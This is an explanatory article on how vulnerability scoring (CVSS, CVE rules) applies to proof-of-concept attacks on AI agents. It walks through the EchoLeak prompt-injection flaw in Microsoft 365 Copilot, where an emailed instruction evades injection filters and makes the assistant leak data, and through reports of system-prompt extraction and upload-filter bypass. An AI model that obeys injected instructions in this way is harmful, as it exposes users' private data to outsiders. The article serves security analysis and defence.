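# How security researchers judge whether a proof-of-concept attack on an AI agent is realistic

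## How vulnerability scoring handles attackers, users and preconditions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions such as running commands or sending messages. The model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one run of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness with text that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend.

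Suppose someone uses an assistant that can read their email and edit their calendar. A friend sends them a dinner invitation with a joke in the description telling any assistant that reads it to add a reminder to bring dessert. When the user asks what is on this week, the assistant reads the invitation and adds the reminder. This is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrived in content the assistant read. If the friend had typed the same line into the assistant's chat box, the injection would be direct. If the user had copied the line from a message into the chat, it would be user-initiated injection, which covers any case where the user types, pastes or opens the text that carries the instructions, knowingly or not. The reminder is the same in all three cases, but much of the argument over real attacks is about how the instruction reached the assistant.

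Researchers who find a serious flaw usually show that an attacker can exploit it with a demonstration called a proof of concept, normally run in a test environment they set up themselves. The researcher chooses the settings, installs the extensions and plays both attacker and victim. Anyone judging the result has to ask how many of those choices a real victim would have made. A precondition is anything that must already be true for the attack to work.

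Software security had a procedure for such questions well before agents existed. Each publicly known vulnerability can get a CVE record, which is a public entry with a unique number. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns technical judgements about a vulnerability into a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams, owns and maintains CVSS. Version 3.1 dates from June 2019 and version 4.0 from November 2023. Scores from both versions still circulate, and the versions treat users and preconditions differently.

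### Who decides what

The researcher finds the flaw, builds the demonstration, reports it and may propose a score, which nobody has to accept. Anyone may apply CVSS, provided they publish the vector string, a short code that lists every judgement behind the score. The vendor then compares the report with its threat model, its statement of the attackers and situations the product is meant to withstand, to decide whether to fix anything and whether to pay a bounty.

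A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign CVE numbers, decides separately whether the flaw gets a CVE record. For a commercial product, the CNA is often the vendor, so one company may decide whether its agent has a flaw, whether the flaw gets a number and how severe it is.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the vendor gets the first opportunity to assign a number, but its refusal is not final, at least on paper. If a vulnerability is already public and the vendor declines or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising organisation (a "Root") must make its own determination. If the Root finds a vulnerability, it has 72 hours from learning of the refusal to direct another CNA to assign a number. A researcher who has not yet published can only use the program's dispute procedure if the CNA determines that no vulnerability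 exists.

The program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that attackers can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Because a policy can be implicit, vendors and researchers can disagree about whether an attack violates one. If a vendor's documentation says users must vet any folder they open with its coding agent, the vendor can argue that an attack through a hostile folder violates no policy. A researcher can answer that people reasonably expect opening a folder to be safe.

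Several of the CVE Program's rules bear on agents. CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not a well-documented change that an authorised user made to the defaults. Bypassing an inherently imperfect detection technique should not by itself count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. This rule affects the filters many vendors use to screen incoming text for injected instructions, since no such filter catches everything. A CNA may not decide whether to assign a CVE number solely on the basis that the product is artificial intelligence. If a CNA cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should err on the side of assigning a number. Most of these rules are recommendations, and the program expects CNAs to use judgement.

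The program recommends disclosing a flaw and assigning it a number if it could cause significant harm, or if someone other than the vendor has to act or assess the risk. When an agent runs entirely on the vendor's servers, a vendor that has already fixed the flaw can argue that neither condition holds.

After the CNA's work, NIST, the US standards agency, adds scores and classifications to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Its analysts sometimes disagree with the vendor. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026), NIST and HCL Software, acting as CNA, agree on six of eight metrics for CVE-2025-31957. HCL rated the obstacles to exploitation as high and the loss of confidentiality as low, while NIST rated the obstacles as low and the loss as high. NIST's analyst had identified no race condition, no need for secrets specific to the installation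 and no need to intercept traffic, and had found no limiting factors listed for confidentiality. In both cases NIST chose the more severe value because no limit was stated, so a vendor that wants an obstacle to count needs to describe it publicly.

Second scores like this are becoming rarer. NIST (2026) announced that from April 15, 2026 it would no longer routinely score vulnerabilities that the CNA had already scored. CVE submissions had grown 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST had not kept up even after enriching a record number in one year, nearly 42,000. It now prioritizes flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws affecting federal systems, and flaws in designated critical software, according to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026). Anyone can still request a separate score by email, but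 unless somebody does, the vendor's score will often be the only official one. Public disagreements like the one over EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that received two severity scores, will therefore be harder to find.

### The exploitability metrics

A CVSS base score combines exploitability metrics, which describe how an attacker reaches and triggers the flaw, with impact metrics, which describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Disputes about realism are mostly about exploitability. FIRST's specification for version 3.1 has four exploitability metrics, and its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) has five.

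| Metric | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | The same values |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low or High, for any condition beyond the attacker's control | Low or High, for security measures the attacker must defeat |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | No such metric | None or Present, for deployment or execution conditions that are not there for security |
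| Privileges Required (PR) | None, Low, High | The same values |
| User Interaction (UI) | None or Required | None, Passive or Active |

The Attack Vector metric gives a higher score the more remote the attacker can be. If a browser downloads a malicious document and a separate program later opens it from disk, the analyst should choose Local, however far away the sender was. If the vulnerable program itself receives the malicious data, the analyst should choose Network. An email assistant that fetches messages on its own looks like the second case. A coding agent that reads a file in a project the user downloaded earlier looks more like the first, even though the file's author may be far away.

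Attack Complexity changed most between versions 3.1 and 4.0. In 3.1, it covers every condition outside the attacker's control except user interaction, which has its own metric. It therefore lowers the severity score equally for address space layout randomisation, a defence that shuffles where a program keeps things in memory, and for a race condition, where success depends on the timing of two events. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that defeating the defence takes far more engineering than repeating an attack until the timing works. Version 4.0 keeps Attack Complexity for defences and puts race conditions under a separate metric, Attack Requirements.

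For agents, a filter that the attacker's text must get past belongs under Attack Complexity. The same injected text may take over an agent on one run and fail on the next, and this unreliability probably belongs under Attack Requirements. FIRST states that Attack Complexity in CVSS 4.0 does not depend on the number of attempts, and its wording for Attack Requirements allows for an attack that someone has to launch several times against one target. However, FIRST was thinking of race conditions, and a model that sometimes ignores an instruction is only loosely similar.

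Privileges Required measures the privileges an attacker must have before the attack begins. An attacker who only has to send an email needs none. In version 4.0, accounts that anyone can create generally do not count as a privilege either, so an attack that requires only a free account to comment on a public code repository would normally rate None.

The User Interaction metric records whether a person other than the attacker must take part in the attack. Version 3.1 allows only yes or no, while version 4.0 divides interaction into passive and active. Passive interaction is limited and involuntary. The user does something ordinary, such as visiting a website where an attacker has planted malicious content, and does not override any protection. In active interaction, the user consciously takes specific steps with the attacker's material or overrides a protection.

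FIRST's examples of active interaction resemble cases later disputed for agents. One is submitting a specific string into a web application, as in self-XSS. Cross-site scripting, or XSS, is an attack in which hostile code runs in a victim's browser as though it belonged to a trusted site. In self-XSS the attacker tricks the victim into submitting that code personally, which makes it similar to user-initiated prompt injection. Another example is dismissing or accepting prompts or security warnings before taking an action, such as opening a file. CVSS can therefore score a flaw that works only if the user pastes the attacker's text or clicks through a warning. Either requirement lowers the score, but not to zero. However, analysts use CVSS only after somebody has determined that a vulnerability exists, so the availability of a metric value does not settle whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability.

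For agents, the harder choice is between None and Passive. In FIRST's glossary, both "attacker" and "user" mean people, so an agent that opens a hostile email by itself is not a user, and its action is not user interaction. But the specifications also refer to participation by a separate user "or user-initiated process". When someone asks an assistant to summarise the inbox and one message contains an injection, the user has not touched that message, which supports None. However, the user did start the process that read it, much as a visitor to a compromised website starts the loading of the page, which supports Passive. Under 3.1, the analyst can choose only None or Required. Researchers often call such attacks zero-click, a label for attacks said to need no action by the victim, but its meaning for agents is disputed because of this ambiguity.

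### What the scorer has to assume

Four rules in FIRST's documents settle, or at least frame, most objections that a demonstration is artificial.

In both versions, the analyst must assume that the attacker has advanced knowledge of the target system, including its general configuration and default defences. A vendor therefore cannot lower the base score by objecting that an attacker would first have to learn which assistant the victim uses or how it handles email. However, if the attacker must obtain a secret that reconnaissance cannot reveal, such as a cryptographic key, and must do so separately for each target, Attack Complexity in 4.0 is High.

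Analysts assume that any configuration the attack needs is in place, so if a flaw works only with an optional feature switched on, they score the product as though the feature were on. CVSS 3.0 listed "the presence of certain system configuration settings" as part of Attack Complexity, but FIRST deleted the phrase in 3.1. A researcher whose demonstration needs a particular extension can cite this rule against a vendor who says that few customers have installed it. The vendor may well be right, but the base score does not depend on how many customers have the extension.

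Under the 4.0 specification, specific configurations should not affect any base metric, yet the new Attack Requirements metric lowers the score for attacks that depend on "specific deployment and execution conditions". FIRST's examples for that metric are a race condition and an attacker who must sit on the network path between the victim and a server, neither of which is a setting. An installed extension or a connected mailbox could plausibly count as either a configuration or an attack requirement, so two careful analysts may produce different vectors.

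Under CVSS 3.1, the target's configuration had to be reasonable. In the user guide for that version, FIRST (2019) excludes configurations that deliberately put the target in a vulnerable state, for example by disabling security features, and those that conflict with documented guidance, such as a non-default setting the vendor says nobody should ever use. This matters for agents because some products let users switch off the approval step before the agent runs a command. If a demonstration requires the user to have done so, critics can object that the configuration was unreasonable. The researcher can reply that the vendor built the switch and advertises it as a convenience.

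The 2023 user guide for 4.0 does not contain that clause. Its glossary defines "reasonable worst-case" as the worst plausible path to exploitation that remains after the analyst has discounted unreasonable paths with high impact and low likelihood. FIRST adds that this is "not a prediction of what will happen". An analyst working in 4.0 could use the entry to reject a contrived setup, but it offers no test as concrete as disabled security features or a documented warning. The CVE Program's rule about settings that an authorised user changed fills part of the gap, but it applies at a different stage, in deciding whether the flaw gets a CVE number.

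Only a gain in access counts as impact. The analyst scores the difference between what the attacker could do before the attack and what they can do after it. In FIRST's example, an attacker who could already read some data gains permission to write it as well. The attack affects integrity, but the confidentiality impact is None because the attacker could already read the data. The friend in the dinner example could send an invitation before the attack and could put entries in somebody else's calendar after it, which is a small gain. A user who injects instructions into their own agent gains nothing if the agent only does what the user could have done by hand. Vendors rely on this reasoning when they argue that a user had already granted the permission the attack seemed to gain.

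Analysts should also limit the impact they score to the final outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. In an example from the 3.1 guide, a web server reveals an administrator's password to a remote stranger. The score is 7.5, for a loss of confidentiality only, because nothing in the description shows that the stranger has anywhere to use the password. If a user with a local account obtains the same password, the analyst may count full control, and the score is 7.8. The same limit applies when an agent leaks a credential.

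Where a researcher does show the further step, FIRST allows the analyst to score two flaws together as a chain, using the exploitability of the flaw that is easier to exploit and the impact of the more harmful one. The 3.1 guide combines a remote flaw with low impact and a local flaw with high impact. By the base formula, they score 6.3 and 7.8 separately and 8.8 as a chain. Attacks on agents often happen in such stages, starting with injected text and followed by a change of settings or an outgoing message. Scoring the chain instead of the individual steps can therefore change the rating by a full severity band.

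### The 3.1 formula

Version 3.1 computes its base score from a published formula. C, I and A are the weights of the confidentiality, integrity and availability impacts, and ISS is an intermediate impact score.

```
ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Scope Unchanged:
  Impact = 6.42 × ISS
  Base score = Roundup( min(Impact + Exploitability, 10) )

Scope Changed:
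  Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15
  Base score = Roundup( min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10) )
```

If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0. Roundup goes up to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. Scope, a metric that exists only in the 3.x versions, is Changed when the damage crosses from the vulnerable component into something under a different security authority, as when a flaw in a virtual machine exposes the computer that hosts it. Version 4.0 drops Scope and asks for separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for any "subsequent system". The weights in 3.1 are these:

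| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 0.85 for Network, 0.62 for Adjacent, 0.55 for Local, 0.2 for Physical |
| Attack Complexity | 0.77 for Low, 0.44 for High |
| Privileges Required | 0.85 for None, 0.62 for Low (0.68 if Scope is Changed), 0.27 for High (0.5 if Scope is Changed) |
| User Interaction | 0.85 for None, 0.62 for Required |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability | 0.56 for High, 0.22 for Low, 0 for None |

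For example, a flaw might let a remote stranger read everything an assistant can read, with no obstacle, no privileges and no user involved. Its ISS is 0.56, so its Impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. Its Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. The sum is 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5. FIRST rates scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as High, and 9.0 and above as Critical, so this flaw is High.

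Analysts can agree on what happened in the demonstration and still score it differently, because changing a single judgement changes the score. If the analyst decides that the user had to do something, the score drops to 6.5, which is Medium. If the analyst instead finds a real obstacle and sets Attack Complexity to High, it drops to 5.9. A Local attack vector lowers it to 6.2. If the only change is deciding that the damage crossed into another security authority, the score rises to 8.6. For a flaw that gives the attacker complete control, with all three impacts High and Scope Unchanged, the user's involvement lowers the score from 9.8 (Critical) to 8.8 (High).

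We can score the dessert reminder the same way. The friend is remote and needs no privileges, the user interacts by asking a question, and the calendar's integrity suffers a little. That gives a score of 4.3, or Medium. With User Interaction set to None, the score is 5.3. According to FIRST, the payment card industry's security standard requires merchants who process cards to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. Either score for the dessert prank would be too high to meet that requirement.

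CVSS scores are given to one decimal place, but they are less precise than that. FIRST's special interest group for CVSS sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then fitted the formula to that ordering, accepting deviations of up to half a point. According to FIRST, a combination of metric values that the group regarded as High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

Version 4.0 bases its scores on expert judgments instead of a similar formula built from metric weights. The group sorted some 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets and asked experts which of two sets was more severe. It then ranked the sets with Elo, the method chess federations use to rate players. Five of the group's more than thirty members marked where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the group averaged their answers. The experts compared descriptions of conventional software flaws, so the score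 summarizes their opinion of how severe such flaws are.

### Severity and likelihood

The base score describes a reasonable worst case in an environment without extra defences, not the probability of an attack. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* stresses that "reasonable" means a plausible, high-impact scenario that fits how people typically deploy the product, rather than the worst case anyone could imagine. A vendor who calls an attack unlikely therefore doesn't contradict a researcher who scores it 9.8.

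CVSS 4.0 accounts for likelihood through its only Threat metric, Exploit Maturity. The value is Attacked if anyone has reported attempts to exploit the flaw or if tools that simplify the attack exist, Proof-of-Concept if demonstration code is public but nobody has reported attacks, and Unreported if there is neither. If nobody sets the metric, it defaults to Attacked, although FIRST estimates that only three to five percent of CVE records have known exploits. Setting it to Proof-of-Concept therefore gives a lower score than leaving it blank.

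The 3.1 equivalent multiplies the base score by 0.94 for a proof of concept, which lowers a 7.5 to 7.1 and a 9.8 to 9.3. FIRST's 3.1 definition of the proof-of-concept value also covers a demonstration that is "not practical for most systems". This metric is about the only place in either version where a scorer can directly record that a proof of concept is real but awkward to use.

Organisations account for local defences through the Environmental metrics, which let them replace base values with ones that fit their own installation. In an example from FIRST's implementation guide, a remotely exploitable flaw in a network device scores 9.3. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall, and to 7.7 if an intrusion prevention system also recognises the attack. A company that blocks its agent from contacting outside servers could likewise lower the confidentiality impact it assigns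 to a data-stealing injection. FIRST recommends checking that a defence works before adjusting the score for it, but does not specify which defences justify which changes.

In CVSS 4.0, customers are responsible for the threat and environmental metrics, since the vendor cannot know how each customer runs the product. Vendors and the NVD typically publish only base scores, which FIRST asks them to label "CVSS-B". A severity score in a headline about an AI agent is therefore almost always a base score, which doesn't account for the likelihood of an attack or for local defences.

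Some organisations use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) alongside CVSS. With SSVC, the analyst answers a short series of questions to decide how urgently to act, rather than to produce a number. Version 4.0 of CVSS includes two of SSVC's questions as optional metrics that do not affect the score. One is whether an attacker could automate the attack. The other is whether the value at stake is, in FIRST's terms, diffuse, as in one person's email account, or concentrated, as in a central database.

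## EchoLeak: one flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot with two severity scores

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. When an employee asks it a question, it searches that person's mail, files and chats and gives the relevant pieces to a language model with the question. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could exploit this by emailing the employee. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question, instructions in the email could make Copilot disclose other data to the sender. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

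Microsoft accepted the report and fixed the flaw, so the argument is about severity rather than whether the attack was real. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 and NIST scored it 7.5. Both assumed that the attack requires no action from the victim, which is debatable.

### The report and the fix

*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives a timeline based on an interview with Adir Gruss, Aim Security's co-founder and chief technology officer. Gruss's team spent about three months working out how Copilot worked internally, and reported the flaw after finding it in January. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim published on June 11, 2025, after the fix was complete. Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" and attributed the delay partly to the flaw's novelty, because it took time to find the right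 teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It published its advisory only for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. The CVE Program's rules give a vendor some room to argue that a flaw like this needs no CVE number, but Microsoft assigned one anyway. Without it, there would be no official severity scores to compare.

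Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. Ravia (2025), writing for Aim in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reports that Aim knew of no victims either. Microsoft runs the service, so it is in the best position to know, but outsiders cannot check its claim. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the flaw is not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities.

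The attack had few preconditions. The victim's organisation had to use Copilot, and the victim had to receive mail from outside. Ravia writes that anyone could be the sender and that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. Aim had a commercial interest in a dramatic finding because it sells protections for AI systems, but Microsoft's own vector also describes a remote attacker who needs no privileges. The demonstration needed no unusual extension or disabled safeguard, so Microsoft had little basis for calling the setup artificial.

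### Two vectors

Microsoft issued the CVE record as the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) and included its own severity score. NIST added a second score to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) a month later, according to the change history in CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The scores and subscores below come from GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a European database's copy of both entries.

| | Microsoft, as CNA | NIST, for the NVD |
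|---|---|---|
| Date added | June 11, 2025 | July 10, 2025 |
| Base score | 9.3 (Critical) | 7.5 (High) |
| Vector, exploitability metrics | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N |
| Vector, scope and impact metrics | S:C/C:H/I:L/A:N | S:U/C:H/I:N/A:N |
| Exploitability subscore | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact subscore | 4.7 | 3.6 |

In both vectors, a remote attacker with no account could exploit the flaw without meeting an obstacle or needing the victim's help, the loss of confidentiality was high, and Copilot stayed available. The vectors differ on whether the damage crossed into another security authority (S, for Scope) and whether the attack harmed integrity. Scope explains more of the gap, because under the 3.1 formula, changing only Scope in NIST's vector raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, while changing only integrity raises it to 8.2.

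NIST gives its reasons in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2025). On Scope, the analyst found it unclear whether a change occurred and noted "No identification of security boundaries being crossed". The analyst was commenting on the available information, which was limited. Microsoft described the flaw in the CVE record in one sentence, saying that "Ai command injection" lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. When NIST analysed the flaw, the record linked only to Microsoft's advisory. A link to Aim's report was added on August 4, but NVD's October edition of the statistics still shows the same values and reasons.

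NIST often reaches this conclusion about Microsoft's flaws. In the July 2025 list, Microsoft rated Scope as Changed for 13 vulnerabilities, and NIST set 12 of them to Unchanged, each time with the same explanation. NIST's score of 7.5 is therefore weak evidence that anyone there studied EchoLeak and concluded that no boundary was crossed.

Microsoft has the better argument. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism that defines and enforces access control, such as an application or an operating system. Copilot was the vulnerable component, but it could disclose mail and documents held in services with their own access controls. FIRST treats a component that serves only the vulnerable one, such as a private database, as part of the same scope, but Outlook and SharePoint serve many other purposes. NIST's value is still defensible because Copilot was already allowed to read all this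 data on the user's behalf, and an analyst could regard Microsoft 365 as one system under one authority.

Aim calls the technique an "LLM scope violation", but "scope" has a different meaning in CVSS, so the term does not settle the matter. Ravia uses it for cases where untrusted text, such as an outsider's email, makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The boundary here is between pieces of text inside the model's input. The attack works because no mechanism enforces access control there, and under CVSS, a boundary counts only where some mechanism does.

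NIST's analyst identified no impact on integrity, and Microsoft's own description mentions only disclosure. But Microsoft rated the integrity impact Low, without explaining why publicly. It may have done so because, in Goldman's account, the attack could also make Copilot hide where its instructions had come from. FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, so an answer shaped by an outsider could count as a small loss of integrity.

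Microsoft has since given each of these scores to a similar-sounding flaw. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists an October 2025 information disclosure flaw in Copilot with the same 9.3 vector. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) lists another, from January 2026, with the 7.5 vector that NIST gave EchoLeak. The one-sentence descriptions don't show whether the flaws differed or the scoring did. Microsoft rated both flaws Critical on its separate in-house severity scale.

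### What "zero-click" means here

Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that the attack worked "without requiring any user interaction whatsoever". Ravia claims only that the attack does not rely on *specific* user behaviour. In Ravia's account, Copilot retrieves content relevant to the user's queries, so the email did nothing until the victim asked a question that led Copilot to it. Goldman writes that Copilot scans emails in the background, which would make the question unnecessary, but Aim's technical report is the better evidence on this point.

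Gruss compared EchoLeak to zero-click attacks on mobile phones. The best known take over a phone when a message arrives, whether or not the owner is using it. EchoLeak required the victim to use Copilot, but not to open the email or do anything unusual. Ravia describes earlier versions that required the victim to click a link or accept an invitation, and the final version required neither. The label "zero-click" is accurate if it means that the victim never clicks on anything from the attacker. It is also useful to companies, because it means that training staff to avoid suspicious emails would not have helped.

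The User Interaction metric in CVSS covers any participation by the victim, not only clicks. An analyst who chooses None can argue that asking questions is how people normally use Copilot, and that the attacker does not have to persuade the victim of anything. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, offers some support for this. It describes passive interaction as limited interaction with both the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload, and EchoLeak's victim deliberately interacts only with Copilot. FIRST's examples of None include an attacker who sends packets to a target system, and sending an email to a mailbox that Copilot searches is fairly similar.

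The opposite reading, that user interaction is Required in 3.1 and Passive in 4.0, fits the text better. Under 3.1, interaction is Required if a user must "take some action before the vulnerability can be exploited", and asking Copilot a question is an action. The search Copilot then runs also fits the phrase "user-initiated process", which appears in both versions. In 4.0, one of FIRST's examples of passive interaction is running an application that calls a malicious program planted on the system. The user never knowingly touches that program, so contact with the payload can evidently be indirect. EchoLeak closely resembles this example, with an email in place of the program and Copilot in place of the application.

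The phrase about user-initiated processes is easy to miss. CERT/CC's *User Interaction*, a reference page from a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, includes the phrase in the newer definition but leaves it out of its summary of the older one.

Microsoft and NIST both chose None, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In the July 2025 list, NIST explains changes from Microsoft's None to Required by saying that the analyst identified browsing, link clicking or file interaction, and changes from Required to None by saying that the analyst identified no interaction. Microsoft's one-sentence description of EchoLeak does not mention the victim's question, so a NIST analyst working from it would have had no reason to choose Required.

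### Did the injection filter make the attack complex?

Microsoft screens the text that reaches Copilot with classifiers trained to detect injected instructions. Aim's email got past these classifiers, and the attack also got past several other safeguards. Both published vectors still list Attack Complexity as Low.

A Low rating for attack complexity is reasonable under CVSS 3.1. Aim needed effort to find a way past the filter, but analysts set the base score as if the attacker already knows the default defences, and FIRST tells them to choose Low if the attack then works repeatedly. Microsoft runs the filter for its customers, so an email that passed it once would probably pass again elsewhere. A filter is also not one of the obstacles that NIST's analysts usually look for, such as a race condition.

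The need for retrieval is a stronger argument for High Attack Complexity. The attack fails if Copilot does not retrieve the email, and the attacker cannot control what the victim asks. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the test email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. However, CVSS 3.1 covers the need for a suitable question under User Interaction, which both bodies rated None, so neither vector reflects it.

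The narrower wording of 4.0 makes High much easier to justify, since an injection filter exists only for security. The fit is imperfect, because FIRST also writes that an attacker who does nothing about such a condition will always fail, whereas a classifier can miss a hostile email by chance. An analyst might also object that the filter's weakness was part of the flaw. Ravia describes the attack as a chain of three vulnerabilities, and it would be odd to lower the score because the attacker had to get past a defective defence. But FIRST's examples of High include getting around memory protections, so a defence can count as an obstacle even when attackers know how to defeat it.

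In CVSS 4.0, the uncertainty about retrieval would fit under Attack Requirements, but nobody seems to have published a 4.0 score to check this against. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the 4.0 severity as pending, and GCVE's copy from November 2026 contains only 3.1 scores.

### What these judgements do to the score

The alternative scores below were calculated with the CVSS 3.1 formula and were not published by Microsoft or NIST. Each keeps the original impact subscore, about 4.717 for Microsoft and 3.595 for NIST, and changes only the exploitability.

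| Judgement | Exploitability | With Microsoft's impact | With NIST's impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.887 | 1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887) → 9.3 | 3.595 + 3.887 → 7.5 |
| User Interaction Required | 2.835 | 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.835) → 8.2 | 3.595 + 2.835 → 6.5 |
| Attack Complexity High | 2.221 | 1.08 × (4.717 + 2.221) → 7.5 | 3.595 + 2.221 → 5.9 |
| Both | 1.620 | 1.08 × (4.717 + 1.620) → 6.9 | 3.595 + 1.620 → 5.3 |

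Counting the victim's question as user interaction lowers Microsoft's score from Critical to High (8.2) and NIST's from High to Medium (6.5). Either result would have been easier to defend than the published scores. Treating the filter as a serious obstacle would lower the scores further, but that change is less well supported by the CVSS 3.1 text. Depending on how these choices are combined, scorers who agree on what Aim demonstrated can rate the attack anywhere from 5.3 to 9.3.

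### Severity after the fix

Microsoft's full vector also includes three temporal values, for unproven exploit code, an official fix and a confirmed report. Under FIRST's weights, these values lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, which is rated High. STAR Labs lists 8.1 for the October 2025 flaw with the same vector, but INCIBE and OpenCVE list EchoLeak as 9.3.

Microsoft's "Unproven" rating for the exploit code is odd, since FIRST defines the term as meaning that no exploit code is available or that an exploit is merely theoretical, and Aim had a working demonstration. Microsoft may have considered only what was public before the disclosure. Changing the value to "Proof-of-Concept" would give a score of 8.4. CVEfeed later counted four public exploits on GitHub, but two of those entries are general collections linked to hundreds of other vulnerabilities.

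CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, assessed EchoLeak with SSVC, the decision method that organisations use alongside CVSS. It recorded no exploitation, an attack that can be automated, and total technical impact, according to GCVE. On the day of disclosure, CISA had first recorded the impact as partial, according to OpenCVE's history. In SSVC, total impact can mean either complete control of the software or disclosure of everything on the system. EchoLeak meets at most the second definition, and even that is generous, because Ravia says the attack could expose only what was in Copilot's context, such as the chat history and any files it had retrieved. CISA's judgement that the attack can be automated is more convincing for sending the emails than for the rest of the attack, which has to wait for each victim to ask Copilot something.

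The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity within the next 30 days. In early July 2025, OpenCVE listed EchoLeak's estimate as 0.13%. By November 16, 2026, GCVE listed the estimate as 7.17%, higher than for about 94% of scored vulnerabilities. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers more than a year earlier, so there should have been no unpatched copies to attack.

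## Copilot and Comet reports: does it count if the user supplies the malicious text?

In user-initiated injection, the user gives the agent the hostile text, whereas the victim of EchoLeak never touched the attacker's email. Vendors can object to such reports on the ground that people may tell their own assistant whatever they like. Microsoft had closed four reports about Copilot for roughly that reason by early January 2026. That same month, it fixed another Copilot flaw in which the hostile instructions also arrived as the user's own input, through a link the user had clicked.

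CVSS counts only a gain in access as impact, which separates these cases fairly well. A user who attacks only their own session gains no new access, but one who unknowingly submits a stranger's instructions may give the stranger access to their files and mail.

### Russell's four reports

John Russell, a cybersecurity engineer, claimed to have found four security issues in Copilot. According to the blog of TecnetOne, a technology company, Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose the system prompt, the standing instructions a vendor gives its model. Russell also got a forbidden file type past Copilot's upload filter by encoding the file as plain text, and ran commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment. Direct and indirect injection apparently count as separate issues.

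Microsoft replied that none of this crossed a defined security boundary, that the effects stayed within the user's own session, and that nobody gained unauthorised data or higher privileges. It closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to HackingPassion's *Microsoft Patches Copilot Vulnerability That Leaked Data with One Click* (2026), a personal blog post. Russell answered that Anthropic's assistant Claude refuses the same inputs, and argued that the problem is therefore Microsoft's input validation, not a limit shared by all language models.

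Russell's comparison is a fair answer to anyone who calls the behaviour unavoidable, because Claude's refusals suggest that Microsoft could have made Copilot stricter. It doesn't answer Microsoft's main reason, which was that nobody else was harmed.

The exposure of the system prompt is the easiest finding to settle. Microsoft's published rules for AI flaws exclude system prompt extraction. But according to TecnetOne's summary, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, says exposure matters if the prompt contains sensitive data, if the developer relies on it to enforce security rules, or if it helps someone get around access controls. TecnetOne does not report that Copilot's prompt met any of these conditions.

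Russell has a better case on the upload filter. Breaking a security policy can count as a vulnerability under the CVE Program's definition, and a ban on certain file types is an explicit policy. But a policy usually protects somebody, and here the user who evaded the filter put the file into their own session. Running commands in the isolated environment has the same problem. A user would have gained something by breaking out of that environment or reaching another customer's data from inside it, but Russell reported commands that ran within it.

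Indirect injection is more concerning because a stranger could write the document that Copilot reads. TecnetOne mentions a similar case in which hidden text in a Word file made Copilot behave erratically and crash. To steal data, though, the stranger also needs a way to receive it. If the effects stayed in the user's session, as Microsoft maintained, the stranger would have learned nothing. Microsoft's ruling therefore looks right for the attacks Russell demonstrated, but it would not cover the same injection combined with a way to send data out.

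### Reprompt and CometJacking

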